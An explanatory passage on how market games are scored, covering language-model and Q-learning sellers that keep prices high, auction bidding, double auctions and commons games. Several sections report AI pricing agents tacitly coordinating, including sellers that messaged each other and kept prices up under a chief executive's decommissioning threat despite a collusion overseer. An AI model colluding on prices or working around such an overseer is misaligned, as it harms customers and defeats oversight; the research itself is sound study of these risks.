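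The average Δ was 0.31 across mixed markets and 0.40 across single-model markets. The difference was not statistically significant, so the results don't show that different models struggle to coordinate. Δ depended more on which models were present. Two Gemini and two DeepSeek sellers scored 0.73, compared with an average of 0.48 for the Gemini-only and DeepSeek-only markets. Two Claude and two DeepSeek sellers scored 0.33, below the average of 0.52 for their single-model markets.

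Lee attributes this to each model's opening price and when it stops changing its price. Claude always opened at 2.50, below Gemini's 3.00. Prices usually fell for about the first 30 rounds, after which Gemini sellers changed their prices in only 8% of rounds and Claude sellers in only 3%. Markets that included Gemini started at a higher price and tended to settle at a higher one.

This seems plausible, but the evidence for the individual pairings is weak. None of the seven mixed markets differed significantly from its single-model counterparts on Lee's main test after correction for multiple comparisons. The market of Gemini and GPT sellers scored 0.05 in the first ten runs and 0.65 in the next ten. The fall in the market with one of each model is better supported, because it was almost the same size in both batches and remained significant on a second test.

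GPT's effect on stability is much clearer. Only 11 of the 100 runs that included GPT sellers settled, compared with 102 of the 120 runs without them. GPT agents kept moving their prices slightly towards their rivals', and the rivals responded.

A market's average Δ also doesn't show how much each model earned. When Gemini and DeepSeek shared a market, the Gemini sellers charged 1.85 on average and the DeepSeek sellers 1.79. Scored separately, Gemini got 0.59 and DeepSeek 0.87. Across the six pairings, DeepSeek earned more than Claude, Claude more than Gemini, and all three more than GPT. Lee compares this to price leadership, in which one firm keeps the price up while followers charge slightly less and win more of the customers. Lee says the same order holds in the market with one of each model, but Claude scored higher than DeepSeek there, 0.16 to 0.12.

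Regulators who look for the seller that led prices up may therefore find the one that gained least of the three models that profited. The ranking probably won't last long. It comes from a single prompt and small models with almost no reasoning, so it is weak evidence of how the same companies' strongest models would price.

### Learned punishment or failure to learn

Two groups of agents can earn the same high Δ for different reasons. Calvano and colleagues follow the economist Joseph Harrington in using "collusion" only for high prices that rest on a scheme of rewards and punishments. Under this definition, a seller keeps its price up because a cut would cost it more in later rounds than it gained at first. Two sellers who have never discovered that a cut would be profitable are not colluding, even if their Δ is just as high.

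This matters because firms would probably soon replace software that missed easy profits, and a cleverer rival could exploit it until then. Sellers who would lose money by cutting their prices have no such reason to change.

The sceptical explanation is that the programs didn't explore enough. Lee cites Abada and Lambin (2023) and den Boer, Meylahn and Schinkel (2022) for it. Suppose a Q-learning program tries a low price a few times early on, while its rival is also pricing at random. The rival happens to choose even lower prices in those rounds, so the program earns little and records a low value for that price in its table. As random choices become rarer, the program hardly ever tries the low price again. If the same thing happens to the rival, both end up with high prices, although either could earn more by cutting its price.

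In an earlier study, Waltman and Kaymak (2008) had Q-learning programs choose quantities in a Cournot market, and the programs produced less than the Nash output. They produced even less when they had no memory and ignored future profits. Such programs can't punish a rival for what it did last round, so Calvano and colleagues suspect that they had failed to learn the best strategy.

Calvano and colleagues tested whether their programs' high prices depended on the threat of punishment. If so, high prices should disappear when future profits hardly count. When the weight on profit one round later was cut from 95% to 35%, Δ fell from over 0.80 to 0.16, not far above the rounding error. Programs without memory also scored only slightly more than rounding would explain. Since random pricing scores about 0.50, these programs must have learned to charge less, which is evidence against a general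 failure to learn.

They also calculated the best response to each program's final strategy. In about half of the sessions at their main setting, both programs were already playing a best response along the path that prices took. On average, a program's profit was only 0.2% below the maximum possible. Programs that explored more were more likely to reach an equilibrium, and their Δ tended to be higher, the opposite of what one would expect if poor exploration were the main cause of the high prices.

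The programs played best responses less reliably in situations that normal play never reached. Their strategies were very rarely best responses in every situation, so carrying out a punishment was not always in the punisher's own interest. The losses in those situations were small, at less than 2% on average.

The most direct way to separate the two explanations is a forced-deviation test, which works as follows:

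1. Let the agents play until their prices settle.
2. Override one agent's price for a single round and set it much lower, for example at the Nash price.
3. Return control to that agent and record both prices until they settle again.
4. Compare the profit of the agent that made the cut, over all these rounds, with what it would have earned without the cut.

If the rival doesn't react and the price cut is profitable, the firm was missing a chance to earn more. If the rival cuts its own price for long enough to make the deviation unprofitable, and prices then climb back, the agents have a punishment that can deter price cuts. In the two-firm market, a firm that cuts its price from 1.925 to 1.66 gains about 0.074 in the first round, but loses 0.115 for each round it earns Nash profits instead of monopoly profits. If each round's profits count for 95% as much as the previous round's, one round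 of punishment is enough to make the cut unprofitable.

The Q-learning programs pass this test against the rivals they trained with. Calvano and colleagues observed the punishment, and Eschenbaum, Mellgren and Zahn (2021) replicated it in *Robust Algorithmic Collusion*. They forced one program down to the price nearest to the Nash equilibrium price, and on average its rival cut its price too, before both gradually returned to their earlier prices.

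The evidence for language models is less direct. Fish and colleagues estimated how each agent's price depended on both firms' prices in the previous round. For each extra 1.00 that its rival had charged, an agent charged 0.10 more with the profit reminder, but only 0.02 more with the ending about undercutting. Fish and colleagues read this as consistent with agents rewarding and punishing each other, and doing so more strongly where prices were higher.

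The DeepSeek-V3.1 replication casts doubt on the second part of that reading. The response was 0.08 with the profit reminder and 0.17 with the ending about undercutting, so the agents that reacted more to their rivals had the lower prices. Sellers who match each other's cuts all the way down to the Nash price would also show a positive response. The regression can therefore show that agents react to each other, but not that their reactions keep prices high.

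In their other test, Fish and colleagues rewound their runs to an early round, replaced an agent's plans with a sentence about avoiding price wars, erased its other notes and let it set a price. The new prices were 0.039 higher on average, about 5% of the monopoly markup. Sentences about undercutting lowered prices by a similar amount.

This is good evidence that the content of the notes affects the price. But the effect is small, and only 239 of the 88,419 sentences in the agents' plans mentioned a price war. The notes could also be wrong about the rival. If an agent keeps its price high to avoid a price war that its rival would never start, the result looks like collusion from outside, even though the rival wouldn't punish a price cut. Researchers could easily test this with the same rewinding method, by forcing a price cut and seeing how the rival responds.

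Lee's results also give some reason for doubt. Gemini and Claude markets had the highest scores, yet after round 30, Gemini sellers answered a new undercut with a cut of their own in the next round only 22% of the time, and Claude sellers only 18%. Many of these undercuts may have been too small to be worth answering, since Lee counted any difference of a cent or more. Nobody forced a large price cut in these markets, so it is unknown how the sellers would have reacted to one.

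In the Gemini runs where prices froze at 3.00, the agents clearly failed to learn. A seller that cut its price to 1.90 while the other three stayed at 3.00 would have earned about fifteen times as much in that round. All four would have earned about six times as much by moving to the monopoly price together. Yet the agents described the situation in their notes as a stable cooperative equilibrium that no firm had an incentive to leave. Notes that mention cooperation are therefore not enough to establish that agents are colluding successfully.

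### Agents that meet a new rival

A program can pass the forced-deviation test with the partner it trained against and still fail to keep prices high with any other. A firm would probably train its pricing software privately, then release it into a market where it meets programs it has never trained with. Eschenbaum and colleagues simulated this by training many pairs of Q-learning programs and then swapping the partners.

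In the simplest version, the two training sessions were identical except for their random starting points. Average scores in training were between 0.70 and 0.87, depending on production costs. When the researchers fixed the programs' strategies and paired them with new rivals, profits fell to about the Nash level on average. Letting the fixed strategies play for longer did not raise profits. When the new rival also had different costs from the old one, the score fell by 72% on average.

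They attribute this to overfitting, meaning that each program had learned to deal with one particular rival. Many strategies can support the same high price in a repeated game, and the pairs had settled on different patterns of punishment and forgiveness. A price that ended a punishment with the old rival might start one with a new rival.

Programs that could keep learning eventually returned to fairly high scores with the new rival, but this again took a very long time. The original training had lasted over two million rounds on average, and few firms in a real market could wait that long.

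So a high Δ from a training session poorly predicts how the same programs would behave against new rivals. Language models may not be as harmless in that situation. In Lee's study, Gemini and Claude sellers scored 0.92 within 200 rounds. They came from different companies and had not trained together in this market, so overfitting to a long-standing partner can't explain their high prices.

Eschenbaum and colleagues also found that Q-learning programs could learn high prices and keep them against new rivals when each program saw only its own previous price. This happened in some of the cost settings, particularly those with higher costs. A program that can't see its rival's price can't recognise a price cut and punish it directly, so these high prices may not count as collusion in Harrington's sense, though customers would still pay them. The researchers conclude that regulators should watch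 for competing firms coordinating the design of their algorithms, because a shared restriction like this could keep prices up even if each firm trained its program separately.

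## How are auctions and trading markets scored?

In the standard pricing market, every seller has the same costs, so a single Nash price serves as the reference. In an auction, each bidder's best bid depends on her own value for the item, which her rivals usually don't know. The reference is therefore a rule that gives a bid for every possible value. In a Bayes-Nash equilibrium, each bidder's rule gives her the highest average payoff against the others' rules, given shared beliefs about how likely each value is.

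### The equilibrium bid in a first-price auction

Suppose *n* people submit sealed bids for a second-hand bicycle. The highest bidder wins and pays what she bid. The bicycle's value to each person is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100 euros, whatever its value to the others, and everyone cares only about average profit. A bidder would make no profit by bidding her full value, even if she won, so she bids less, or "shades" her bid.

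To find out by how much, suppose that her rivals all bid the fraction (n − 1)/n of their values. If she bids b, she beats any rival whose value is below nb/(n − 1), so her chance of beating all n − 1 of them is proportional to b^(n − 1). If her own value is v, her expected profit is proportional to

(v − b) × b^(n − 1)

A higher bid improves her chance of winning but leaves less profit if she wins. The two effects balance when (n − 1)(v − b) = b, which gives

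b = (n − 1)v/n

She should therefore shade her bid by the same fraction as her rivals, which makes the rule an equilibrium. *The Price of Anarchy in Auctions* (Roughgarden, Syrgkanis and Tardos, 2016) derives the case of two bidders, who each bid half their value. With ten bidders, each bids 90% of their value. *Open vs. Sealed* (2026) describes the rule more intuitively. Each bidder assumes that her own value is the highest and bids what she then expects the highest rival value to be. With two rivals and a value of 90, she bids 60.

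An evaluator can compare bids, revenue or efficiency with this equilibrium. For example, three bidders might have values of 90, 60 and 30 euros. In the table, the bid error is the average distance between the actual and equilibrium bids, as a percentage of the average equilibrium bid. Efficiency is the winner's value divided by the highest value.

| | Bids | Bid error | Revenue | Efficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
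| Equilibrium | 60, 40, 20 | 0% | 60 | 100% |
| Uneven shading | 50, 54, 27 | 26% | 54 | 67% |
| All bids halved | 30, 20, 10 | 50% | 30 | 100% |

With uneven shading, two of the three bidders bid too much, yet the seller earns less than in equilibrium and the bicycle doesn't go to the bidder who values it most. When everyone halves their bid, the seller loses half the revenue, but efficiency is perfect because that bidder still gets the bicycle. An efficiency score would therefore not detect bidders who all lowered their bids by the same proportion.

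Revenue also depends on the bidders' values in a given auction. With three bidders in equilibrium, revenue averages 50 euros, but the 60 in the first row isn't a sign of unusually aggressive bidding. The evaluator should either average over many auctions or calculate the equilibrium bids for the same values.

In a second-price auction, the highest bidder wins but pays only the second-highest bid. A bidder can do no better than bid her true value, whatever the others do. Suppose a bicycle is worth 60 euros to her. Bidding 70 changes the result only when the highest rival bid is between 60 and 70, and then she wins but overpays. Bidding 50 changes the result only when the highest rival bid is between 50 and 60, and then she misses a profitable purchase. She doesn't need to predict her rivals' bids, and an evaluator can score her bid knowing only her value.

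The two formats also have the same benchmark for average revenue, which is 50 euros in the three-bidder example. Kagel and Levin describe this equality as a well-known result for bidders who have independent private values and care only about average profit.

### Language models as bidders

Shah, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Bidders Preserve the Mechanism-Level Orderings of Human Bidders*, used the same measure of bid error to test five language models. Three copies of a model bid against each other in a single auction, each with its own value and an instruction to maximise expected profit. The human figures are approximate because the researchers reconstructed them from summary statistics in earlier laboratory studies.

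| Bidders | First-price error | Second-price error |
|---|---|---|
| Humans | 24.8% | 5.6% |
| GPT-4o | 27.6% | 8.7% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 24.1% | 9.7% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 27.1% | 3.0% |
| GPT-5-mini | 0.1% | 0.2% |
| Llama-3-8B | 38.2% | 54.9% |

For comparison, a bidder that always bid its full value would have a first-price error of 50%. GPT-5-mini, the only reasoning model of the five, bid almost exactly as theory prescribes. All five models date from 2025 or earlier, so a newer reasoning model would probably do at least as well in auctions this simple.

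GPT-5-mini was much less accurate when the item was worth the same to everyone and each bidder had only a noisy estimate of that worth. The highest bidder in such an auction tends to be the one whose estimate was most inflated, so bidders have to allow for this when they bid. The model's error in first-price auctions of this kind was 30%, based on only 30 bids.

The error also leaves out whether bids were too high or too low. In a second-price auction where the bidders' values were related, the error was 9.3% for humans and 10.7% for GPT-4o, but 80% of the humans' errors were overbids and 92% of GPT-4o's were underbids. Overbids raise the seller's revenue and underbids lower it, so an evaluator who suspects bidders of holding prices down needs to report the direction of the errors too.

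The information given to agents can also change their bids. In *InfoBid* (2025), language-model bidders with full information bid exactly what they estimated the item was worth to them, as theory prescribes. When told they were in a group of high-value bidders, they tended to bid less.

### Scoring bids or payoffs

A large error in a bid may cost the bidder very little. Suppose again that three people bid for the bicycle and two follow the equilibrium rule. If the third values it at 30 euros, she should bid 20, and bidding 25 instead reduces her expected profit from 0.90 to 0.70 euros. If she values it at 90 euros, she should bid 60, and bidding 75 instead reduces her expected profit from 24.30 to 15 euros. Her bid is 25% too high in both cases, but she loses 0.20 euros of expected profit in the first and 9.30 euros in the second.

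Harrison (1989), in *Theory and Misbehavior of First-Price Auctions*, objected to experiments that seemed to refute the Nash model of bidding. The experimenters had measured how far bids were from the prediction, but Harrison thought it more natural to measure expected payoffs. He concluded that the evidence was not strong enough to reject the simple models.

Cox, Smith and Walker (1992), whose research Harrison had criticised, replied in a comment with the same title. Smith is Vernon Smith, who devised the index of monopoly effectiveness. They pointed out that Harrison had reconsidered only a small part of the evidence, and that his payoff measures tested a model in which bidders are neutral about risk. A bidder who dislikes risk may willingly give up some average profit for a better chance of winning, and a measure of lost average profit would count that choice as a mistake.

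Harrison's point is strongest for small errors. Bidding 10% too high or too low costs a bidder only about 3% of her expected profit, except at the very highest values. Overbidding by 25%, roughly the size of the errors that humans and several of the models made in first-price auctions, costs at least 22%. That loss isn't negligible, even if it amounts to only a few cents for a bidder with a low value.

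Payoff scores also don't measure how small errors affect other people. Suppose all three bidders bid 10% below equilibrium. The seller's revenue falls by 10% and the bidders' combined profit rises by 20%, yet no bidder could gain more than about 3% by changing her own bid alone. A score based on how much profit each bidder gave up would rate this group very close to equilibrium. That score is a reasonable way to judge whether an agent bids competently, but an evaluator who wants to know whether a group of agents harms the seller should score revenue or whether bids are above or below equilibrium.

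### Programs that learn to bid

In *Artificial Intelligence and Auction Design*, Banchio and Skrzypacz (2022) had pairs of Q-learning programs bid against each other in up to a million auctions. Both programs valued every item at 1 and chose among 19 bids, from 0.05 to 0.95. The paper's one-round benchmark is for both to bid 0.95. Over 1,000 runs, the seller's average revenue per auction settled at 0.95 in second-price auctions but only 0.24 in first-price auctions.

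The first-price bidders score 0.79 on an interpolation index that runs from 0 at the benchmark revenue of 0.95 to 1 at the lowest possible revenue of 0.05. Every auction is 100% efficient whoever wins, because both bidders value the item equally.

These programs kept no record of earlier bids, so they couldn't follow a rule such as "bid high if my rival outbid me last time". Unlike Calvano and colleagues' pricing programs without memory, they still settled far from the one-round equilibrium. Banchio and Skrzypacz tested several explanations for the low bids in first-price auctions, and the best supported is that a winner gains by lowering its bid until it only just beats its rival. In a second-price auction, the winner's bid doesn't affect what it pays, so it gains nothing by bidding lower.

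Suppose both programs bid 0.30 and one tries 0.40. It wins more often, so the other starts losing and tries different bids, and eventually both may bid 0.40. Each now earns less than its stored estimate for bidding 0.30, so both drift back. The low bids disappeared when the researchers gave the programs, after each auction, the lowest bid that would have won. A program could then calculate that 0.30 would have lost to 0.40, and it lowered its estimate for 0.30. Google began giving bidders this information in 2019, when it moved its display-advertising auctions to the first-price format.

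Later work suggests that the result is less general than it looks. *Revenue in First- and Second-Price Display Advertising Auctions* (2023) found that the low bids depended on the parameters of the Q-values. It also identified a second one-round equilibrium in the first-price auction, in which both programs bid 0.90. Using this equilibrium as the zero point would lower the score only from 0.79 to 0.78.

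*Designing Auctions when Algorithms Learn to Bid* (Rawat 2023, revised March 2026) varied many settings at once. With Q-learning programs and constant values, the auction format had almost no effect on revenue, while the number of bidders changed it by about 11% of the average. With more sophisticated learning programs, second-price auctions raised more money. The order reversed for pacing programs, which lower their bids so that a fixed budget lasts over many auctions.

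Pacing can make low revenue look like collusion. An advertiser with little money left has to bid low whatever its rivals do, and an evaluator whose benchmark omits budgets will count the whole revenue shortfall as suppressed bidding. Rawat warns that the two causes look alike in outcome data but call for opposite remedies. Major advertising platforms rely mainly on pacing, so evaluators of real advertising auctions should include budgets in the benchmark.

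### Prices and efficiency in double auctions

The usual reference for a double auction is the competitive equilibrium. Suppose four buyers each want one item and value it at 10, 8, 6 and 4 euros, while four sellers each have one item, with costs of 3, 5, 7 and 9 euros. At any price between 6 and 7 euros, two buyers want to buy and two sellers want to sell, so the market clears at the competitive quantity of two items. The gains from trade are (10 + 8) − (3 + 5) = 10 euros.

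Evaluators can measure how far trade prices are from the 6-to-7 range, or what share of the possible 10-euro gain the traders achieved. These measure different things. Suppose the buyer with a value of 10 buys from the seller with a cost of 7, the buyer at 8 from the seller at 5, and the buyer at 6 from the seller at 3. All six people can profit, but the total gain is only 9 euros, because including the buyer at 6 and the seller at 7 adds 1 euro more in cost than in value. The efficiency ratio, which is the share of the 10 euros achieved, is still 90%.

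Traders need very little skill to score well on efficiency. In *Allocative Efficiency of Markets with Zero-Intelligence Traders*, Gode and Sunder (1993) replaced human traders with programs that submitted random bids and offers. The programs didn't learn or look for profit. When the rules stopped them from buying above their value or selling below their cost, efficiency rose close to 100%. Gode and Sunder concluded that the efficiency of a double auction comes largely from its structure.

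*Allocative Efficiency and Traders' Protection Under Zero Intelligence Behavior* replicated the result but found that it depended crucially on a subtle assumption about the trading rules. The ban on losses is also arguably a bit of good sense built into the traders rather than a feature of the market. Even so, an efficiency score alone doesn't show how much the agents contributed. If a group of AI agents achieves 97% in a market where random traders achieve 95%, the market's rules account for most of the efficiency. The agents have captured two of the remaining five percentage points, or 40%.

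*Evaluating LLM Agent Collusion in Double Auctions* (Agrawal, Teo and colleagues, 2025) scored prices instead. Five language-model buyers valued each lot of metal at $100, and five language-model sellers valued it at $80. Each could trade at most one lot per round for 30 rounds, at the average of the matched bid and offer. The researchers judged the sellers against a competitive price of $90. They also recorded how closely the sellers' asking prices agreed, the sellers' total profit, and another model's rating of how strongly each seller's reasoning suggested coordination.

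| Condition | Average trade price | Total profit |
|---|---|---|
| Sellers can send each other messages | $90.52 | $451 |
| No messages | $87.71 | $613 |
| Messages, with an overseer | $86.24 | $365 |
| Messages, with pressure from the chief executive | $96.26 | $378 |
| Messages, overseer and pressure | $96.16 | $450 |

Sellers who could send messages showed more signs of coordination and asked for higher prices. An overseer that watched for collusion lowered prices, except when the sellers also had a message from their chief executive. The chief executive told them that management was tracking the average price of their completed trades and threatened to decommission them if they didn't maintain healthy margins. Sellers who held out for high prices may therefore have been following instructions, whether or not they were also coordinating, as Agrawal and colleagues acknowledge.

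The $90 benchmark is weak because it is only one of many competitive prices. All the buyers have the same value and all the sellers have the same cost, so the market clears at any price from $80 to $100. Agrawal and colleagues chose the midpoint, which splits the gains equally, but every other price in that range is just as competitive, including the $96.26. The differences between conditions are still informative, especially the jump under pressure, but they can't establish that a price is above the competitive level. Giving the traders different values and costs, as in the four-buyer example, would narrow the range of competitive prices.

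Efficiency may be more revealing here. Every trade adds $20 of gains, so efficiency is the number of trades divided by the possible 150. If the profit figures are totals for all five sellers, dividing them by the average margin gives roughly 43 trades with messages, 79 without, and 23 under pressure. Traders who picked a new price at random between $80 and $100 every round would average 75 trades. So the sellers with messages probably got slightly better prices but lost many sales, and the group made fewer mutually beneficial trades than random pricing would have produced.

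### A minimum for every equilibrium

When bidders' values come from different ranges, even equilibrium bidding can give the item to someone who doesn't value it most. Suppose one bidder's value lies between 0 and 100 and her rival's between 0 and 200. She bids closer to her value than he does because she faces a stronger opponent. Roughgarden and colleagues give the equilibrium formulas, under which she bids about 46 if her value is 80, and he bids about 43 if his is 100. She wins, so the item goes to a bidder who values it at 80 instead of one who values it at 100, and efficiency is 80%.

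Equilibria soon become too complicated to calculate as the number of bidders or items grows, but it is still possible to prove a lower bound on their welfare. In a first-price auction for one item, every Bayes-Nash equilibrium achieves on average at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, of the best possible welfare. The same bound holds when many items are sold at once in separate first-price auctions, provided that an extra item never adds more value to a large bundle than to a smaller one contained in it.

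Roughgarden and colleagues prove a simpler version with a minimum of one half, which works as follows:

1. Suppose the bidder with the highest value, v, bid v/2 instead of her usual bid. Either she would win and make a profit of v/2, or she would lose because somebody else had bid at least v/2.
2. In both cases, her profit from this bid plus the price in the original auction would be at least v/2.
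3. In equilibrium, no bidder can raise her expected profit by switching to half her value. On average, the bidders' actual profits plus the price must therefore come to at least half the highest value.
4. The bidders' profits plus the price are the total welfare.

Replacing the bid of v/2 with a carefully chosen random bid raises the minimum to 63%.

The condition on bundles is important. Hartline, Hoy and Taggart (2023), in *Robust Analysis of Auction Equilibria*, describe auctions in which each bidder wants a particular set of items and has no use for part of it. With m items for sale, some equilibria achieve only 1/m of the best welfare. They also prove that in single-item auctions, with suitable reserve prices and some conditions on the bidders' values, the seller's revenue is at least 31% of the best possible.

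If a group's average efficiency over many auctions is clearly below the 63% floor, and the conditions hold, the agents are not playing any one-round equilibrium. Suppose ten bidders with values between 0 and 100 take turns winning, whatever their values. The winner's value averages 50 and the highest of the ten values averages 91, so efficiency is 55%. If only three bidders take turns, efficiency is 67%, which is above the floor. A score above 63% therefore doesn't rule out collusion or incompetence.

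In *Price of Anarchy of First-Price Auctions in Agentic Markets*, Trivedi, Eisenstein and colleagues (2026) study markets where AI agents bid for the right to answer users' prompts. If at least two bidders always value a prompt at half the average top value or more, the guaranteed share of the maximum possible welfare rises from 63% to about 82%, because a strong runner-up limits how far the winner can bid below its own value. If all the bidders' values are independent, an earlier result already guarantees 86.5%.

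They simulated such a market with 110 language models and more than 30,000 prompts. A model's value for a prompt was its estimated chance of answering correctly minus its running cost. The efficiency floor for this market was 79.9%, and approximate equilibrium bidding achieved 99.2%. When they searched for a bad equilibrium, efficiency was still 98.8%. Assigning prompts at random achieved 54%, and sending every prompt to the single best model achieved 78%.

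The bids came from a program that solves for equilibria, so the 99.2% measures how well the auction's rules work when bids are near equilibrium, not how well the models bid. The auction becomes less efficient when bidders shade their bids below their values by different amounts. In the private-value auctions that Shah and colleagues ran, GPT-5-mini shaded by almost exactly the theoretical amount, and GPT-4o mostly shaded too little. In a market with both, GPT-4o would sometimes win prompts that GPT-5-mini valued more.

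## How are public-goods and commons games scored?

An evaluator can often work out both reference outcomes for a public-goods or commons game in a few lines, because in most of these games everyone knows everyone's payoffs. In an auction, by contrast, the equilibrium depends on values that bidders keep private.

### The share contributed

Suppose n players each start with an endowment E. Player i pays cᵢ into a common fund and keeps the rest. The organiser multiplies the fund by m and divides it equally among the players, so player i ends up with

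E − cᵢ + (m/n) × C

where C is the total contributed. Paying in 1 more costs a player 1 and returns m/n. If m is smaller than n, this is a loss whatever the others do, so in the one-round equilibrium nobody contributes. The group's total payoff is

nE + (m − 1)C

If m is greater than 1, the total rises with every contribution, and the social optimum is for everybody to contribute everything. The equilibrium total is nE and the best total is mnE, so the interpolation index is

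(m − 1)C / [(m − 1)nE] = C/(nE)

The score is the share of the endowments that the players contributed. In the street-lighting example, n is 10 and m is 3. If each household has 20 euros and together they pay in 80 of the 200, they score 0.40. Their total payoff is 360 euros, which is 40% of the way from 200 to 600.

The two firms in the Cournot market scored 0.50 on output and 0.75 on profit, but in this public-goods game the choice score and the payoff score always agree because payoffs are linear in contributions. The efficiency ratio is harder to interpret because it can't fall below 1/m. Households that pay nothing are 33% efficient when m is 3, and they would be 67% efficient if m were 1.5.

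The index describes the group and can mislead when an evaluator applies it to one player. Suppose three players each have an endowment of 1, and m = 1.5. If two contribute and one doesn't, the fund grows from 2 to 3 and pays each player 1. The contributors end up with 1 each, the same as if nobody had contributed, and the free-rider ends up with 2. On a scale where the payoff from no contributions is 0 and the payoff from full contributions is 1, the contributors score 0, the free-rider scores 2, and the group scores 0.67.

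### The rent from a shared resource

In a commons game, overuse lowers the return to everyone. Suppose n users of a lake choose how many days to fish. User i fishes for xᵢ days, and the total is X. After costs, each day earns a − bX, so user i earns

xᵢ(a − bX)

The users' combined earnings above what their time would bring elsewhere are the rent. One more day brings a user a − bX but lowers the return on each of that user's own days by b. The user therefore stops when a − bX = bxᵢ. If all the users are alike, each fishes for a/[b(n + 1)] days, and the total rent is na²/[b(n + 1)²]. A single owner would choose X = a/(2b) and earn a²/(4b). Dividing the first rent by the second gives the share that survives in equilibrium:

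4n/(n + 1)²

Two users keep 89% of the maximum rent, four keep 64%, eight about 40% and twenty about 18%. Each user ignores the cost that an extra day imposes on the others, and that cost grows with the number of others.

The algebra is the same as in the Cournot market, where the two firms also earned 89% of the maximum joint profit in equilibrium. In that market, though, limiting output raised prices for customers.

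Some fishery models predict a worse outcome than the Nash equilibrium. In the models that Walker, Ostrom and Gardner (1989) tested, users look only at the average return, ignore the damage their own use does, and keep adding days until the rent is gone. An evaluator could assign 0 to that outcome instead of to the Nash equilibrium. Eight users at the Nash equilibrium would then score 0.40.

### Eight people and their tokens

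*Common-Pool Resources and Institutions* (Ostrom, 2002) summarises a long series of laboratory tests of this model. The baseline comes from *Rent dissipation in a limited-access common-pool resource* (Walker, Gardner and Ostrom, 1990). Eight people each received either 10 or 25 tokens per round, which they divided as they chose between the shared resource and an activity with a fixed return.

The group does best by investing a total of 36 tokens in the resource. In equilibrium, each of the eight users invests 8 tokens, for a total of 64, and the group earns 39% of the optimum. This matches the formula, which gives 32/81. The equilibrium is the same whether each user has 10 tokens or 25.

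*Covenants with and without a Sword* (Ostrom, Walker and Gardner, 1992) added opportunities for players to talk and to fine one another. The table gives the average yield as a percentage of the optimum. Its last column is the interpolation index, calculated from the yield minus any fines and the fees for imposing them.

| Condition | Tokens each | Yield | After fees and fines | Index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
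| No discussion | 10 | 34% | | −0.09 |
| No discussion | 25 | 21% | | −0.31 |
| One discussion | 25 | 55% | | 0.26 |
| Repeated discussion | 25 | 73% | | 0.55 |
| Repeated discussion | 10 | 99% | | 0.98 |
| Fines, no discussion | 25 | 37% | 9% | −0.50 |
| One discussion, then fines | 25 | 85% | 67% | 0.45 |
| Discussion, then a vote for fines | 25 | 93% | 90% | 0.83 |

Groups that couldn't talk did worse than the equilibrium on average, and much worse when they had more tokens. As with the two firms' swings in output, a group can earn less than the equilibrium payoff if its investment varies between rounds, even if the average is exactly at the Nash level. For example, a group that invests 56 tokens in one round and 72 in the next averages the Nash level of 64, but it earns 69% of the optimum in the first round and nothing in the second, for an average of 35%.

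Ostrom also reports that in many experiments, nobody played the equilibrium strategy even though the group's average was close to it. A group score near 0 is therefore weak evidence about how any member reasons.

Fines alone made matters worse because people imposed them so often that the cost outweighed the benefit of lower use. An evaluator who reported only the 37% would have called the fines a success. Talking helped far more, and information alone doesn't explain why. In an experiment by Moir that Ostrom cites, the experimenter told participants the best joint strategy, and they changed their use for only one round.

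### When the resource regrows

In these experiments, unlike in a real lake, heavy use in one round did not shrink the resource in the next. The equilibrium is harder to determine when it does.

Suppose a lake holds 100 tonnes of fish. Whatever is left at the end of each month doubles, up to 100 tonnes. Five boats can then take 10 tonnes each per month forever.

If everyone knows which month is the last, each boat will take all it can in that month. In the month before, a tonne left in the water becomes at most 2 tonnes, of which the boat can expect a fifth, or 0.4 tonnes, so it does better to take the tonne now. The same reasoning applies to every earlier month, so in equilibrium the boats empty the lake in the first month and get 20 tonnes each. If they had all held back, each would have caught at least 120 tonnes over the twelve months.

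If there is no known last month, restraint can also be an equilibrium. Suppose each boat values a tonne caught next month at *δ* times a tonne caught this month. Each of the five boats plans to take 10 tonnes a month until any boat takes more, and then to take everything it can. Sticking to the plan is worth 10/(1 − *δ*) tonnes to a boat, while breaking it yields the 60 tonnes that the others leave and nothing afterwards. Sticking to the plan is therefore at least as good when *δ* is 5/6 (about 0.83) or more. With two boats, *δ* only needs to be 2/3 or more.

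The required *δ* also depends on the point at which the stock collapses. If the fish die out whenever fewer than 60 tonnes remain, the safe catch falls to 8 tonnes per boat. A boat that breaks the plan then gets 68 tonnes, and *δ* must be at least 0.88.

A Nash benchmark for this lake could therefore be total collapse in the first month or a full catch forever. To choose between them, an evaluator has to specify the horizon, discounting and collapse point, and should check that the agents received the same information.

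People don't necessarily find the better equilibrium when there is one. *Rent Dissipation and Probabilistic Destruction of Common Pool Resources* describes experiments in which using a shared resource could destroy it. When the equilibrium carried a substantial risk of destruction, every group destroyed the resource, usually quickly. Another version had a second equilibrium that was safe and close to the best possible outcome, but groups failed to settle on it.

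### Survival, efficiency and equality

GovSim avoids the problem by not using an equilibrium. In its fishing version, five language-model agents share a lake like the one above for twelve months and can talk between catches. The lake collapses if the stock falls below 5 tonnes. GovSim mainly measures how long the stock survives, how efficiently the agents use it and how equally they share the catch. Efficiency is the total catch divided by the largest sustainable total, here 12 × 50 = 600 tonnes. Equality is 1 minus the Gini coefficient, a standard measure of inequality.

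All three are necessary, as some invented groups illustrate:

| Behaviour | Survival | Efficiency | Equality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each takes 20 tonnes in month one | 1 month | 17% | 100% |
| Each takes 1 tonne every month | 12 months | 10% | 100% |
| One takes 46 tonnes a month, the rest 1 each | 12 months | 100% | 28% |

In the 2024 GovSim test, even the best model failed in almost half of its runs. Communication was critical to success, much as Ostrom and colleagues had found with people. The GovSim paper attributes most failures to agents that did not work out the long-term effects of their own catch. This suggests that poor planning, rather than greed, caused much of the damage, and newer models may well plan better.

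### Forty-one models in six games

A much larger test returns to equilibrium benchmarks. In *Cooperative Profiles Predict Multi-Agent LLM Team Performance in AI for Science Workflows*, Kumar, Bharathwaj and Jurgens (2026) ran 41 open-weight language models, with 0.6 billion to 70 billion parameters, through six games. In the standard set-up, two groups of five agents played for five rounds, and each model had 50 runs per game.

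Kumar and colleagues score play by its distance from a Pareto optimum, an outcome in which nobody can gain without somebody else losing. A score of 0 means Pareto-optimal play and 1 means Nash play, so the scale runs in the opposite direction from the interpolation index used so far.

The table lists five of the games. Choices run from 0 to 10 in each, and the last column follows from the payoff formulas.

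| Game | Choice | Nash reference | Pareto reference | Is the Pareto reference also an equilibrium? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weakest link | Effort | 0 | 10 | Yes |
| Collective risk | Contribution per round | 0 | 1.25 | Yes, at 1.0 |
| O-ring | Withdrawal for production | 0 | 6 | Yes |
| Common pool | Extraction | 10 | 0 | No |
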